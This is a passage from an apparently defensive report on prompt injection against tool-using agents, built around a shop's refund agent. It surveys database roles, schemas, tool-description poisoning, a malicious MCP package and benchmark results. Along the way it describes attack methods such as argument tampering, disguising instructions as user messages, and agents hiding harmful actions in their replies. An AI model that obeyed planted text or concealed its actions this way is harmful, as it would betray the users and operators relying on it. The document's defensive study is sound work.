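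A read-only role prevents the agent from changing the order through a query. The agent can still read all the addresses and put them in its reply, or omit the ticket. If the role can also read tables containing login tokens or payment details, the agent can disclose those too.

"Read-only" can mean several things. *AgentNLQ* (2026), a system that answers questions with SQL, blocks queries containing any of nine kinds of statement, such as insert, update and delete. Like any denylist, this fails if it omits a dangerous statement. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) sets the database connection to read-only mode and calls this a hard boundary. The mode is more dependable than a denylist, but a PostgreSQL session can normally change it, so a harness that forwards arbitrary commands may let the agent turn it off. The safest approach is to use a database role without write permission and add read-only mode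 as an extra layer.

Even a read-only role may be able to change data through a stored function, which is a small program kept in the database. A query that appears only to read can call one. PostgreSQL normally runs a function with the caller's permissions, but a developer can make it run with its owner's permissions instead. The shop might have such a function for granting store credit, so that its website can grant credit without general write access. By default, PostgreSQL lets every role call a new function. If nobody has withdrawn that permission, the agent can call the function and grant the attacker credit.

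A read-only connection would stop that function from changing ordinary tables, but it might not stop a function that sends an email or contacts another server. The shop therefore has to list the functions the agent's role can call and check what each one does.

A query that only reads data can also do damage by running too long. Wang and colleagues got one open-source agent to join such large tables that it stopped responding for 30 minutes. In their test the request came from a user, but a ticket could contain the same request. A time limit on queries mostly solves this problem. A limit on the number of rows returned, such as the default of 50 in *SQL Query Engine*, slows a leak, but an agent that can send more queries can still fetch the rest.

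**A database role limited to the current customer's rows** prevents the most serious disclosure. If the agent asks for all addresses, it receives only the sender's. This comes close to the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is reading. The harness must take the customer's identity from a verified login and set it before the model reads the ticket. If the model can supply the customer number, an attacker can ask it to supply someone else's.

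Many agents use one shared database account for all users. Wang and colleagues describe this as a separate weakness, because the database then can't identify the user behind a query. A shared connection can still be safe if the harness sets the customer's identity for every request. If the harness skips this step, the agent may answer one customer with the previous customer's rows.

If the row-limited role includes write access, the agent can still mark the sender's own order as refunded, because that row belongs to the sender. To prevent this, the shop would have to forbid changes to the column that records refunds or remove write access. The sender's rows may also contain information the sender shouldn't see, such as an employee's note about suspected fraud, and limiting rows doesn't hide columns. Tables without a row limit remain as open as before, and a function that runs with its owner's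 permissions may bypass the row limits. The agent can also still leave the ticket out of its summary, since no database role controls what the agent writes.

Row limits also don't fit every task. An employee who asks for a summary of the day's complaints needs the agent to read many customers' tickets, so a role limited to one customer's rows is too narrow. The shop could run the agent separately on each ticket, under the role of the customer who wrote it, and use ordinary code to count the results. A malicious ticket could then distort its own entry but couldn't reach other customers' data. The summary would be less useful, because no model would read the tickets together and connect 30 complaints about the same courier that were worded differently.

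For some questions, the shop might give the agent access only to totals. The agent then can't read individual rows, but a user may still be able to work out one person's data by combining totals. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total without a region that has only one taxpayer. The difference is that person's tax. Attacks like this, which use a series of permitted queries, worked in 16 to 44% of attempts on the four models in DB-GPT, in 12% on BigQuery and never on Databricks. To prevent them, the database could refuse totals that cover too few people and limit how many overlapping totals one user can request.

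*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects to designs that restrict agents to queries written in advance, because developers would have to predict every future task. It proposes that the database track where data comes from and keep unsanitised text out of the model's prompt. This would cause few problems for most of the shop's columns, since an agent that checks a delivery date doesn't need the customer's delivery note. The ticket is harder, because nobody knows how to remove every possible instruction from a complaint while keeping its meaning. The shop's agent will have to read it, preferably under a role that can see only that customer's orders and can't call any function that gives anything away.

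## Structured API calls and what fixed fields prevent

The shop's refund API is a much narrower tool than a database connection or a shell. The agent enters an order number, an amount and a reason chosen from a list, and the API returns a refund number and a status. This is a structured API call, in which a schema sets the fields of the request and response and the type of value each field may hold. The shop could also replace some of its other tools with structured calls. For example, the agent could get a delivery date and a status code from a courier's API instead of opening the courier's tracking page.

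### The case for fixed fields

The argument that structured APIs are the safest tools has three premises:

1. Every response follows a schema.
2. A schema leaves an outsider little room to write an instruction.
3. If no instruction reaches the model, an injection has nothing to work with, and the agent does its job.

How well they hold depends on the kind of value:

| Value in the response | What the schema fixes | Can it carry an instruction? | Can an outsider make it false? |
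|---|---|---|---|
| Number, such as a star rating | Type and range | No | Yes |
| Yes/no value, such as "item arrived damaged" | Two possible values | No | Yes |
| Option from a fixed list, such as a return reason | The permitted words | No, if the shop wrote the list | Yes |
| Product review | Only that it is text | Yes | Yes |
| Error message | Often nothing | Yes, if it repeats an outsider's text | Yes |

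A schema restricts what reaches the model only if the harness enforces it. A bug or break-in could cause a courier's server to send a sentence in the delivery-date field, and the model will read that sentence unless the harness rejects values of the wrong type.

Error messages often escape this check, because many APIs send them as sentences written for programmers. Some also repeat the input that caused the error. If a customer types an instruction where an order number belongs, the API may repeat the instruction in a reply saying it can't find that order. The customer's text then reaches the agent in a message from the shop's own system. An API that returns only error codes from a fixed list avoids this.

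Some data types leave no room for instructions. In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) argue that this is true of whole numbers, decimals, yes/no values and options from a developer's list. It isn't true of a list that marketplace sellers can add to, because a seller could add an instruction as an option. A number with no upper limit could in principle encode a sentence, since computers store text as numbers, but the model would have to decode it first. Limiting the number to a range such as 0 to 10 prevents this.

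Many schemas also contain free text. In *InjecAgent*, an early benchmark for indirect injection, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) assessed which fields an attacker could write in. For a tool that returns reviews of doctors, they judged that an attacker could write in the "content" field but not in "name" or "rating". On a site where reviewers choose their own display names, an attacker could write in the "name" field too.

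Zhan and colleagues examined 330 tools and found that only 17, or 5%, return text outsiders can change. This supports the schema argument for most tools. But an attacker needs only one such tool, and the 17 cover emails, websites, shared notes and product reviews, which are among the things people most want an agent to read.

A fixed field can still hold a value that is valid but false. A customer can claim that a parcel arrived damaged when it didn't, and the agent then pays a refund, as the shop told it to. The shop loses money even though nobody has hijacked the agent. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares based on social media, which an attacker could mislead by posting many negative messages about a company. They consider this distinct from prompt injection. The usual protection is to check the claim against another record.

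### Turning free text into restricted types

Jacob and colleagues also built a defence on the data types that can't carry instructions. It extends Willison's dual LLM pattern, in which a quarantined model reads and a privileged model acts. The privileged model can have the quarantined model's answer inserted into an email, for example, but it can't read the answer and so can't base decisions on it. This rules out many useful agents. Jacob and colleagues let the privileged model read the answer if it consists only of numbers, yes/no values and options from a fixed list.

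They tested this on three agents:

- A shopping agent's quarantined model read each product review and returned two numbers, for how strongly the review supported the product and how relevant it was. The privileged model received the median of each and the number of reviews.
- A scheduling agent's quarantined model turned an email thread into a list of time slots from a fixed set. The privileged model compared them with the user's calendar.
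- A bug-fixing agent's quarantined model read a bug report and returned a category, file numbers and line numbers. The privileged model then tried to repair the code without seeing the report.

These are the results in the first version of the paper, with attack success counted per scenario:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
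|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The planted text never reaches the model that acts, so the zero attack success rates depend little on the use of old models and static attack texts. The defence did not measurably reduce the usefulness of the shopping and scheduling agents, because a few numbers or time slots contain most of what they need. It made the bug-fixing agent far less useful, because a programmer's description of what went wrong doesn't fit into a category and some line numbers.

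A later version of the paper reduced this loss by adding a planner. The planner receives the restricted summary and a clean copy of the code, and writes three repair plans. Another model, which has read the bug report, picks the best plan but returns only that plan's number. The agent fixed 45.0% of bugs this way, compared with 68.3% without the defence, so it still lost about a third of its successes.

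Stricter separation suits some tasks even less. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that planning everything before seeing outside text is a poor fit for software engineering, where an agent must keep reading feedback and changing its approach.

The restricted types don't stop an attacker from hijacking the quarantined model and making it return false values. A planted review can make the model report strong support for a bad product. The median limits the effect of one such review, but an attacker who wrote two of a product's three reviews controls the median.

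The guarantee also covers only the text the developer chose to convert. The shopping agent's privileged model still reads the rest of the product page, which on a marketplace comes from an unknown seller. In the scheduling agent, ordinary software copies the meeting description into the calendar without showing it to the privileged model. Another agent that reads the calendar later could still follow an instruction in the description, as Gemini did in the attacks by Nassi and colleagues.

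An order number and a request type would be enough to handle many of the shop's refunds and late parcels, but not an email from a customer who describes an odd smell from a battery. The list of request types therefore needs an option that sends the email to an employee.

### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Researchers have tested agents with structured tools since 2024, mostly with two benchmarks. Zhan and colleagues built InjecAgent by combining each of 17 tools with each of 62 attacker instructions, which gave 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions would harm the user directly, for instance by transferring money or unlocking a door, and 32 would steal private data. The researchers gave the agent a ready-made tool result containing the instruction and looked at what it did next, so the agent didn't have to plan anything.

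GPT-4, prompted to reason between tool calls, obeyed in 24% of cases. Its rate rose to 47% when the researchers put a fixed sentence before the instruction to give it more weight. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained specifically to call tools obeyed in about 7% of cases with or without that sentence. The prompted GPT-4 fetched the private data in about a third of the theft cases, and once it had the data, it sent it to the attacker 98% of the time. (All these rates leave out answers that the researchers couldn't interpret.)

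*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the test more realistic. Its agents had to choose tools and use them in sequence in four simulated environments: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a user task and an attacker goal. A program checks the state of the environment afterwards, so a planted instruction can't affect the score.

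The most effective fixed text looked like an important message from the user and succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. Its success rate in Slack was 92%, perhaps because outsiders controlled much of the text that the tools there returned. One travel goal, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker, never succeeded. The agent often did only one of the two. More capable models were generally easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it.

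The best current models score close to the maximum on these tests. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported that attacks with fixed goals succeeded in 0.0 to 2.2% of single attempts on AgentDojo tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for the same environments, found that a static attack succeeded in under 10% of cases against an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

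However, a score near zero can be misleading, because an agent that makes no payments, even legitimate ones, can't pay an attacker. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default prompt, but the agent often put off payments when the user had left details open. The researchers had to tell it that it had enough information to act before they could test its resistance properly.

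Results from static attacks are also a poor guide to how well adaptive attackers would do. *AutoDojo* added a detector called PIGuard to DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which stopped the static attack completely but reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. An adaptive attack still succeeded in 8.2% of cases, a higher rate than the static attack had reached without the detector. In a 2026 red-teaming competition, human attackers had some success against all 13 models.

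### Changing an argument in a permitted call

A narrow endpoint limits what a hijacked agent can do. However persuasive an email is, the agent can't use the refund API to delete a table. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple filter that limits the agent further. GPT-4o chose the tools it needed for the user's task before reading any outside text, and could then use no others. Attack success dropped to 7.5%. The filter worked well when the user only wanted something read and the attacker wanted something sent or changed.

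Restricting an agent to the tools its task needs can't help when the attack needs the same tools, as it did in 17% of the cases. Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and an attacker has planted text in that invoice. Both need the payment tool. The attacker only has to change the payee or the amount in a call the agent was going to make anyway, which is called argument tampering.

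Fixing an agent's whole plan in advance only partly protects it from prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* gives the example of an agent that plans to read a calendar and email its contents to John. Text planted in the calendar can't add a step to that plan, but it can change the content of the email.

Gong and colleagues tested whether models resist small changes as well as they resist obvious hijacking. One of their examples is an assistant that writes a workshop announcement from planning notes. An attacker could plant an instruction to print a slogan instead of the announcement, or one to change only the starting time, from 10 to 11 a.m. The researchers used a language model to write many attacks that make small changes like the second one, and people checked that the intended results were wrong or harmful.

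On AgentDojo tasks, attacks aimed at an incorrect result that resembled the right one succeeded in 3.4 to 16.4% of single attempts, compared with at most 2.2% for the fixed goals. The gap was larger for language tasks such as answering questions from documents. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, attacks succeeded within three attempts in 3.2% of cases for a fixed goal and 36.7% for an incorrect result. This may be because models have learned to reject instructions that obviously abandon the user's task, and attacks that seek an incorrect result don't obviously abandon it. That would also fit Watson and colleagues' tests on supplier documents, where the most successful attack was to falsify a value.

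The model that wrote these attacks had the user's request and an acceptable answer, which most outsiders don't have. But a supplier who sends an invoice can easily guess that somebody will ask the agent to pay it.

The risk also depends on how much the user leaves the agent to decide. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the agent had to work out what to do, and in 13.9% when the user had specified everything. The groups are small, but the direction makes sense. The harness can compare the agent's call with the request if an employee states the account and the amount, but not if the employee just says to pay the invoice.

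An argument is safest when the agent can't supply it. If the shop's refund API had a field for the bank account, an attacker could try to change it. An API that always refunds the card used for the order doesn't need that field. The amount can often come from the order record, and the harness can accept only order numbers that belong to the customer whose email the agent is reading. For supplier payments, the account should come from the shop's own list of suppliers instead of the invoice.

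This makes the agent less useful. For example, the order record can't provide the amount of a partial refund for a scratched table, because that amount is a matter of judgement. The shop then has to either accept some risk, up to the £100 cap, or have an employee approve the amount.

### Instructions in tool descriptions

Even an API that returns only numbers comes with text that the model reads, because each entry in the harness's list of tools includes a description in ordinary language. The shop's own programmers wrote the description of the refund API, but if the shop connects a tool from another company through MCP, that company writes the description.

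*MCPTox* (2025) tests what happens when such a description contains a malicious instruction, an attack it calls tool poisoning, a term it credits to the security company Invariant Labs. The instruction reaches the model before the agent has called any tool, so a schema for the tool's responses doesn't protect against it. For example, the description of a currency converter that returns a single number could contain an instruction to do something with the user's files.

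*ETDI* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any malicious tool that poses as a legitimate one. It notes that standard MCP had no built-in way to verify who made a tool, so an attacker could copy a well-known company's tool description and claim the company's name. It proposes tool definitions that let software verify who made them. This would expose an impostor, but it wouldn't stop a verified company from writing a harmful description.

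A model's resistance to planted text in tool results doesn't reliably predict its resistance to the same text in a tool description. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in AgentDojo with identical instructions in one place or the other. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the instructions succeeded in 8.8% of cases when placed in tool results and 74.6% when placed in descriptions. Against GPT-4.1, they succeeded in 54.9% of cases in tool results and 6.8% in descriptions. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was more resistant in one test was less resistant in the other.

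These are extreme cases. For half of the models, testing only tool results understated the higher of the two attack success rates by at most 1.4 percentage points. Averaged over all 13 models, attacks succeeded in 37.5% of cases through tool results and 31.5% through descriptions. *MCPTox* found that attacks written for tool results succeeded much less often when moved to descriptions, but this evidently isn't true of every model. The 37.5% average also shows that older models, several of which were in this group, are far from saturating AgentDojo.

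Two defences, repeating the user's request and marking outside text, worked much better against instructions in tool results than against instructions in tool descriptions. A filter that also considered the descriptions reduced both kinds of attack.

The shop can check tool descriptions more easily than email. It uses only a few tools, and their descriptions are short and rarely change, so an employee can read each one before connecting the tool. The harness can then refuse any changed description until someone approves it.

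### The postmark-mcp package

Reading a tool's description doesn't help if the harm is in the tool's code. In 2025 somebody published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public site from which programmers download software. The package let an agent send email through Postmark, an email service for companies. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and hadn't published its own MCP server on npm.

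The first 15 versions of the Postmark-MCP package worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025 according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, sent a blind copy of every email to an outside server. Koi, the security company that discovered this, reports that the attacker took Postmark's public code and added one line.

Nobody knows how many emails the attacker received. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that a fifth were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. ThaiCERT counts 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. Koi's estimate could well be too high, because one organisation may download a package many times and Koi sells protection against malicious packages.

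The agent called the tool to send a message to a customer. The tool sent it, but also added the extra recipient internally, where the model couldn't see this. This was not a prompt injection, because a fixed program using the package would have leaked the same emails.

A model that never obeyed planted text would therefore have been no safer, and a check on the arguments the agent passed to the tool would have found nothing wrong. The shop would need the usual precautions for outside software, such as confirming who publishes a package and reviewing each update before installing it. Staying on version 1.0.15 would have prevented the copying, but the shop would still have been giving its email to software from an impostor.

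## Measured attack success across tool types

The shop could drop the riskiest kinds of tool if agents obeyed planted text more often through some kinds than others. Researchers and AI developers have published figures comparing attack success across tools, but their categories only partly match the five kinds of tool. For instance, "computer use" means the agent looks at screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard, so it can involve a browser, an email program or almost any other program with a window. None of the comparisons has a separate category for database queries.

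### The Gray Swan competition

The security company Gray Swan ran the largest comparison as a public contest with $40,000 in prizes. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers supported it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

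Each attempt began in the middle of a task. Participants could read the conversation so far, in which a user had asked for something harmless, and they knew which harmful action to trigger. They then wrote part of the text that the agent would read next, such as an email, a comment in a code file or an advertisement on a web page. The agent had one turn to respond, in which it could make several tool calls. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

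| Setting | Scenarios | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use (calls that return text, for shopping, healthcare, finance and so on) | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

(Four of these 41 scenarios come from a trial round that the researchers left out of the results.)

The highest attack success rate across settings is about twice the lowest. Across models, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a factor of 17. An agent's model is therefore a much better predictor of its attack success rate than the setting.

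The order of the settings also differs between models. In Dziemian and colleagues' results, attacks succeeded more often on computer use than on tool use for at least two models, Opus 4.5 (1.1% versus 0.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% versus 8.9%). These were the most and least resistant models in the contest, respectively. Dziemian and colleagues write that tool use was the most vulnerable setting for every model except Opus 4.5, but their figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro contradict this.

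The averages also cover different groups of models. The computer use average excludes Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.1 and SecAlign-70B because they can't read images. Open-weight models like these were generally easier to attack, so excluding these three probably lowers the computer use average.

Dziemian and colleagues report margins of error below 0.2 percentage points. They are calculated as if every attempt were independent, but participants reused tricks that had worked. The computer-use rate also comes from only eight scenarios, and a different eight might have produced a quite different rate.

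The success rates understate how often the models obeyed, because an attack counted only if the model's reply also hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply then passed the check about half the time. Only about a quarter of Opus 4.5's replies passed, so it must have obeyed in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its 0.5% success rate. These figures are not broken down by setting. A coding agent normally ends by listing what it changed, which may make a harmful change harder to hide than a harmful email. If so, coding would look safer in the table even if the agents obeyed just as often.

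One family of attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Slightly different versions of it succeeded in 21 scenarios on nine models. No setting had more than 18 scenarios, so the attack must have worked in at least two settings. But the most successful techniques mostly differed between settings. Only one, chaining a harmful shell command to a harmless one, was among the top three in more than one setting.

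### Anthropic's results for coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives separate results for coding, computer use and browsing. The table shows the success rate per attempt, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All models were tested without safeguards and with "thinking" switched on, which lets them reason before they act.

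| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |

At first sight the browser is much the worst of the three. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 66 times as often there as in coding. But Sonnet 5 did worst on computer use, and the three columns come from tests that differ in much more than the tool:

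- In the coding test, the attacker was Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan. It had developed its attacks on earlier models in the same 40 scenarios, and it made 200 attempts in each.
- Shade also attacked the agents in the computer-use test, again with 200 attempts per scenario, but here it could optimise its attacks directly on the 14 test cases.
- The browser attacks came from professional human red-teamers, who had ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Anthropic had selected environments in which the agent always saw the attack.

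A high attack success rate for browsers could therefore mean that browsers are dangerous, that the human attackers were better than Shade, or that agents in the other tests sometimes never saw the planted text. The card doesn't include enough information to separate these explanations.

The ranking of coding and browser use reverses when attack success is counted per scenario instead of per attempt. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in coding and 3.70% in the browser, but at least one attack succeeded in 33% of the coding scenarios and only 9% of the browser ones. This is because Shade had 200 tries at each coding scenario, while the red-teamers had ten at each browser scenario.

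An average can also hide differences between scenarios. Opus 5's 0.54% on computer use corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Roughly one attempt in 13 worked in that scenario.

Thinking apparently made Opus 4.8 safer in coding but easier to hijack in the browser. With thinking switched off, the attack success rate rose to 17.44% in coding and fell to 17.8% in the browser, making the two nearly equal. Anthropic doesn't explain why the rates moved in opposite directions.

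Comparing models within one column is safer. Opus 5's attack success rates were about 13 times lower than Opus 4.8's in coding and computer use, and about nine times lower in the browser. The tools were the same, so the improvement must come mostly from the model. The coding figures may somewhat overstate newer models' resistance, since Shade had been refined against older ones. Results also depend on the attacker. Sonnet 5 has the lowest browser rate in the table, but adapted injections in BrowseSafe++ succeeded against it on 31% of tasks.

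Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to show a large difference between tools. When the model used thinking and had no safeguards, Shade attacks never succeeded in coding, even with 200 attempts per scenario. In computer use, they succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts and, within 200 attempts, in 78.6% of scenarios.

Most of that contrast probably came from the attacker. Opus 4.5 with thinking had earlier resisted every attack in the computer-use test, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan to get a stronger version of Shade. Against Opus 4.6 with thinking and the same kind of tool, the old version had a success rate of 0% and the stronger version had a success rate of 78.6%. Coding attacks had also had a success rate of 0%, but by July they succeeded against Opus 4.8, a later model, in 23 of 40 scenarios. Either the attacks had improved or the newer model was worse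 at resisting them.

### Probes and auto mode

Anthropic's products add two safeguards to the model. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In some products users can also switch on auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. An attack then has to get its text past the probes and its action past the classifier. These are the results for the same tests with safeguards, again with thinking:

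| Model | Coding, with probes | Computer use, with probes | Browser, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% (4 of 40) | 0.25% (1 of 14) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09% (5 of 40) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.41% (11 of 40) | 0.46% (3 of 14) | 0% (0 of 129) |

In coding, the probes reduced the attack success rate per attempt by about 70% for every model except Mythos 5, where they made little difference. In computer use, the reductions ranged from 28% to 54%. This may be because screenshots are harder to inspect than text. Anthropic didn't test that explanation, but some detectors did poorly on screenshots in BrowseSafe++.

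The number of scenarios with a successful attack sometimes rose when Anthropic added probes, which filter incoming text. For Mythos 5 in coding, it rose from 8 to 11. The increase was probably due to chance, since a filter is unlikely to make scenarios easier to attack. Success in a scenario probably often depends on one or two lucky attempts out of 200, and a second run produces different ones. A difference of a few scenarios between two models or two tools is therefore weak evidence that one is more vulnerable.

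Auto mode had a much larger effect. Nearly a third of the browser attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 without safeguards. With auto mode, none succeeded against Mythos 5, and only one attack in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8. The large gap between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 disappears with the safeguards on. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, which always uses at least the probes, so the unprotected browser figures don't describe a product that anyone can buy.

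Even if no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios (the 95% limit, using the rule of thumb of three divided by the number of scenarios). This limit applies only to attackers like those in the test. Anthropic doesn't say whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks after auto mode had blocked them, and adaptive attacks generally defeat defences that pass static tests. The browser test also doesn't show how much legitimate work auto mode blocks.

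### Repeated attempts

If each of an attacker's attempts succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This formula can be checked against real results in Anthropic's card. After the first competition, Gray Swan built a new benchmark with 28 scenarios, and people again searched for attacks on current models. Gray Swan then selected 1,130 attacks that tended to work on several models. The table compares the measured success rates with those the formula predicts from a single attempt.

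| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | about 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | about 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | about 3% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simple formula gives 1 − 0.969¹⁵ = 0.376, nearly twice the measured rate. The likely reason, as with Sonnet 5 in BrowseSafe++, is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt works 14% of the time in 22% of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.22 × 0.14, or 3.1%. Within 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed in 90% of the weak scenarios and none of the others, or about 20% of all scenarios. Many other mixtures would fit the two figures as well, but any mixture of easy and hard scenarios pulls the total below what the simple formula gives.

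The same pattern had been starker for Opus 4.6 on computer use, where 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would succeed in practically every scenario. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, equivalent to 11 of 14 scenarios, so all 200 attempts failed in the other three.

The average over many scenarios may therefore be of little use to the shop. If reading complaints with a refund tool is one of the weak scenarios in the example, a persistent attacker succeeds nine times in ten, but if it's one of the others, he fails even after a month of trying. The shop can find out which it is only by testing its own agent with its own tools.

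The benchmark results also match the competition's finding about models. On identical scenarios, the attack success rate within 15 attempts ranged from 2.0% for Opus 5 to 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The lowest rate for another company's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included some. Any such safeguards should have lowered the other models' rates, so this difference can't explain why Anthropic's models did better. But Anthropic helped to build the benchmark and published these results itself.

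### Results by domain in DTap

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents by field of work, across 14 fields, instead of by tool. It includes more than 50 simulated copies of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. In the indirect tests, a user makes a legitimate request, but an attacker has planted text somewhere. Almost all the agents refused the same malicious goals when the researchers stated them openly, so the attacks had to disguise them.

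An automated attacker developed each attack on an agent running GPT-5.1, with up to ten rounds of revision. The researchers then used the finished attacks unchanged on other agents. For those agents the attacks were static, and the researchers had kept only attacks that had already worked once. These are the success rates per scenario for two of the agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and an agent built with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and Gemini 3 Pro:

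| Domain | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 56.0% | 77.9% |
| Medical services | 51.7% | 49.1% |
| Telecom services | 49.5% | 54.7% |
| Customer records | 40.6% | 69.9% |
| Office workflow | 35.8% | 65.9% |
| Legal | 26.6% | 56.3% |
| Customer service | 23.4% | 75.1% |
| macOS | 20.4% | 34.6% |
| Files | 17.6% | 59.5% |
| Travel | 11.7% | 84.2% |
| Windows | 7.7% | 13.9% |
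| Finance | 7.1% | 60.0% |
| Browser | 4.5% | 62.2% |
| Research | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Average | 25.2% | 55.7% |

Coding was the safest setting in the Gray Swan competition, but here it is the most dangerous domain for Claude Code and the second most dangerous for the Google agent. This is partly due to the model, since Sonnet 4.5 was already weak in Anthropic's own coding test, where Shade succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts.

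The domain rankings also differ between the two agents. Travel is the worst domain for the Google agent but among the safer ones for Claude Code, and their browser rates differ by a factor of 14. The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.26, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Chen and colleagues write that agents were less vulnerable in services that handle money, such as PayPal and travel booking. Claude Code's results fit this, but the Google agent's rates for travel and finance are both above its average.

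Domains are also a poor proxy for tools, because each domain's success rate combines attacks made by different routes. DTap's attackers could plant text in the environment (in an email or a review, for example), in a tool's description, or in a "skill", a packaged set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Across all of DTap's tests, including those in which the user was the attacker, planting text only in the environment worked 19.7% of the time on Claude Code and 26.7% on the Google agent, while planting it only in tool descriptions worked 31.4% and 63.4% of the time. A domain with more poisoned tool descriptions would therefore have a higher success rate for that reason alone.

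The harness also affected how often attacks succeeded. With GPT-5.2 as the model, attacks succeeded in 46.7% of indirect scenarios when the agent ran in OpenAI's Agents SDK and in 35.6% when it ran in OpenClaw. Agents completed nearly the same share of legitimate tasks in both, 80.5% and 78.5% respectively. Some agents in the Agents SDK made a harmful call and then refused to make it. Chen and colleagues suspect this happens because the harness encourages several calls at once, so the model can't process the first result before it requests the next action.

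### When the tool is the attacker's target

The comparisons so far sort attacks roughly by where the agent works. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, instead tested which tool an attacker can most easily get an agent to misuse. They studied GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. They planted instructions in a document open in another program, and following any of these instructions would break the GPT's rules.

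| Tool the attacker wanted misused | Document in another program | File in the GPT's knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Python interpreter | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Web browser | 89.2% | 93.8% |

The test that produced these near-equal rates was too easy to show whether the choice of tool matters. The user told the GPT to carry out the instructions in the document, so the model had good reason to treat them as the user's own wishes. Wu and colleagues also tried each attack three times and counted it as successful if any try worked. If the tries were independent, a success rate of 57% per try would be enough to reach 92%. Success rates this high can hide real differences between tools. Each tool also had a different forbidden task (a violent picture, a listing of system folders, an erotic story), so any difference in the rates could have come from the task.

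### Training as an explanation

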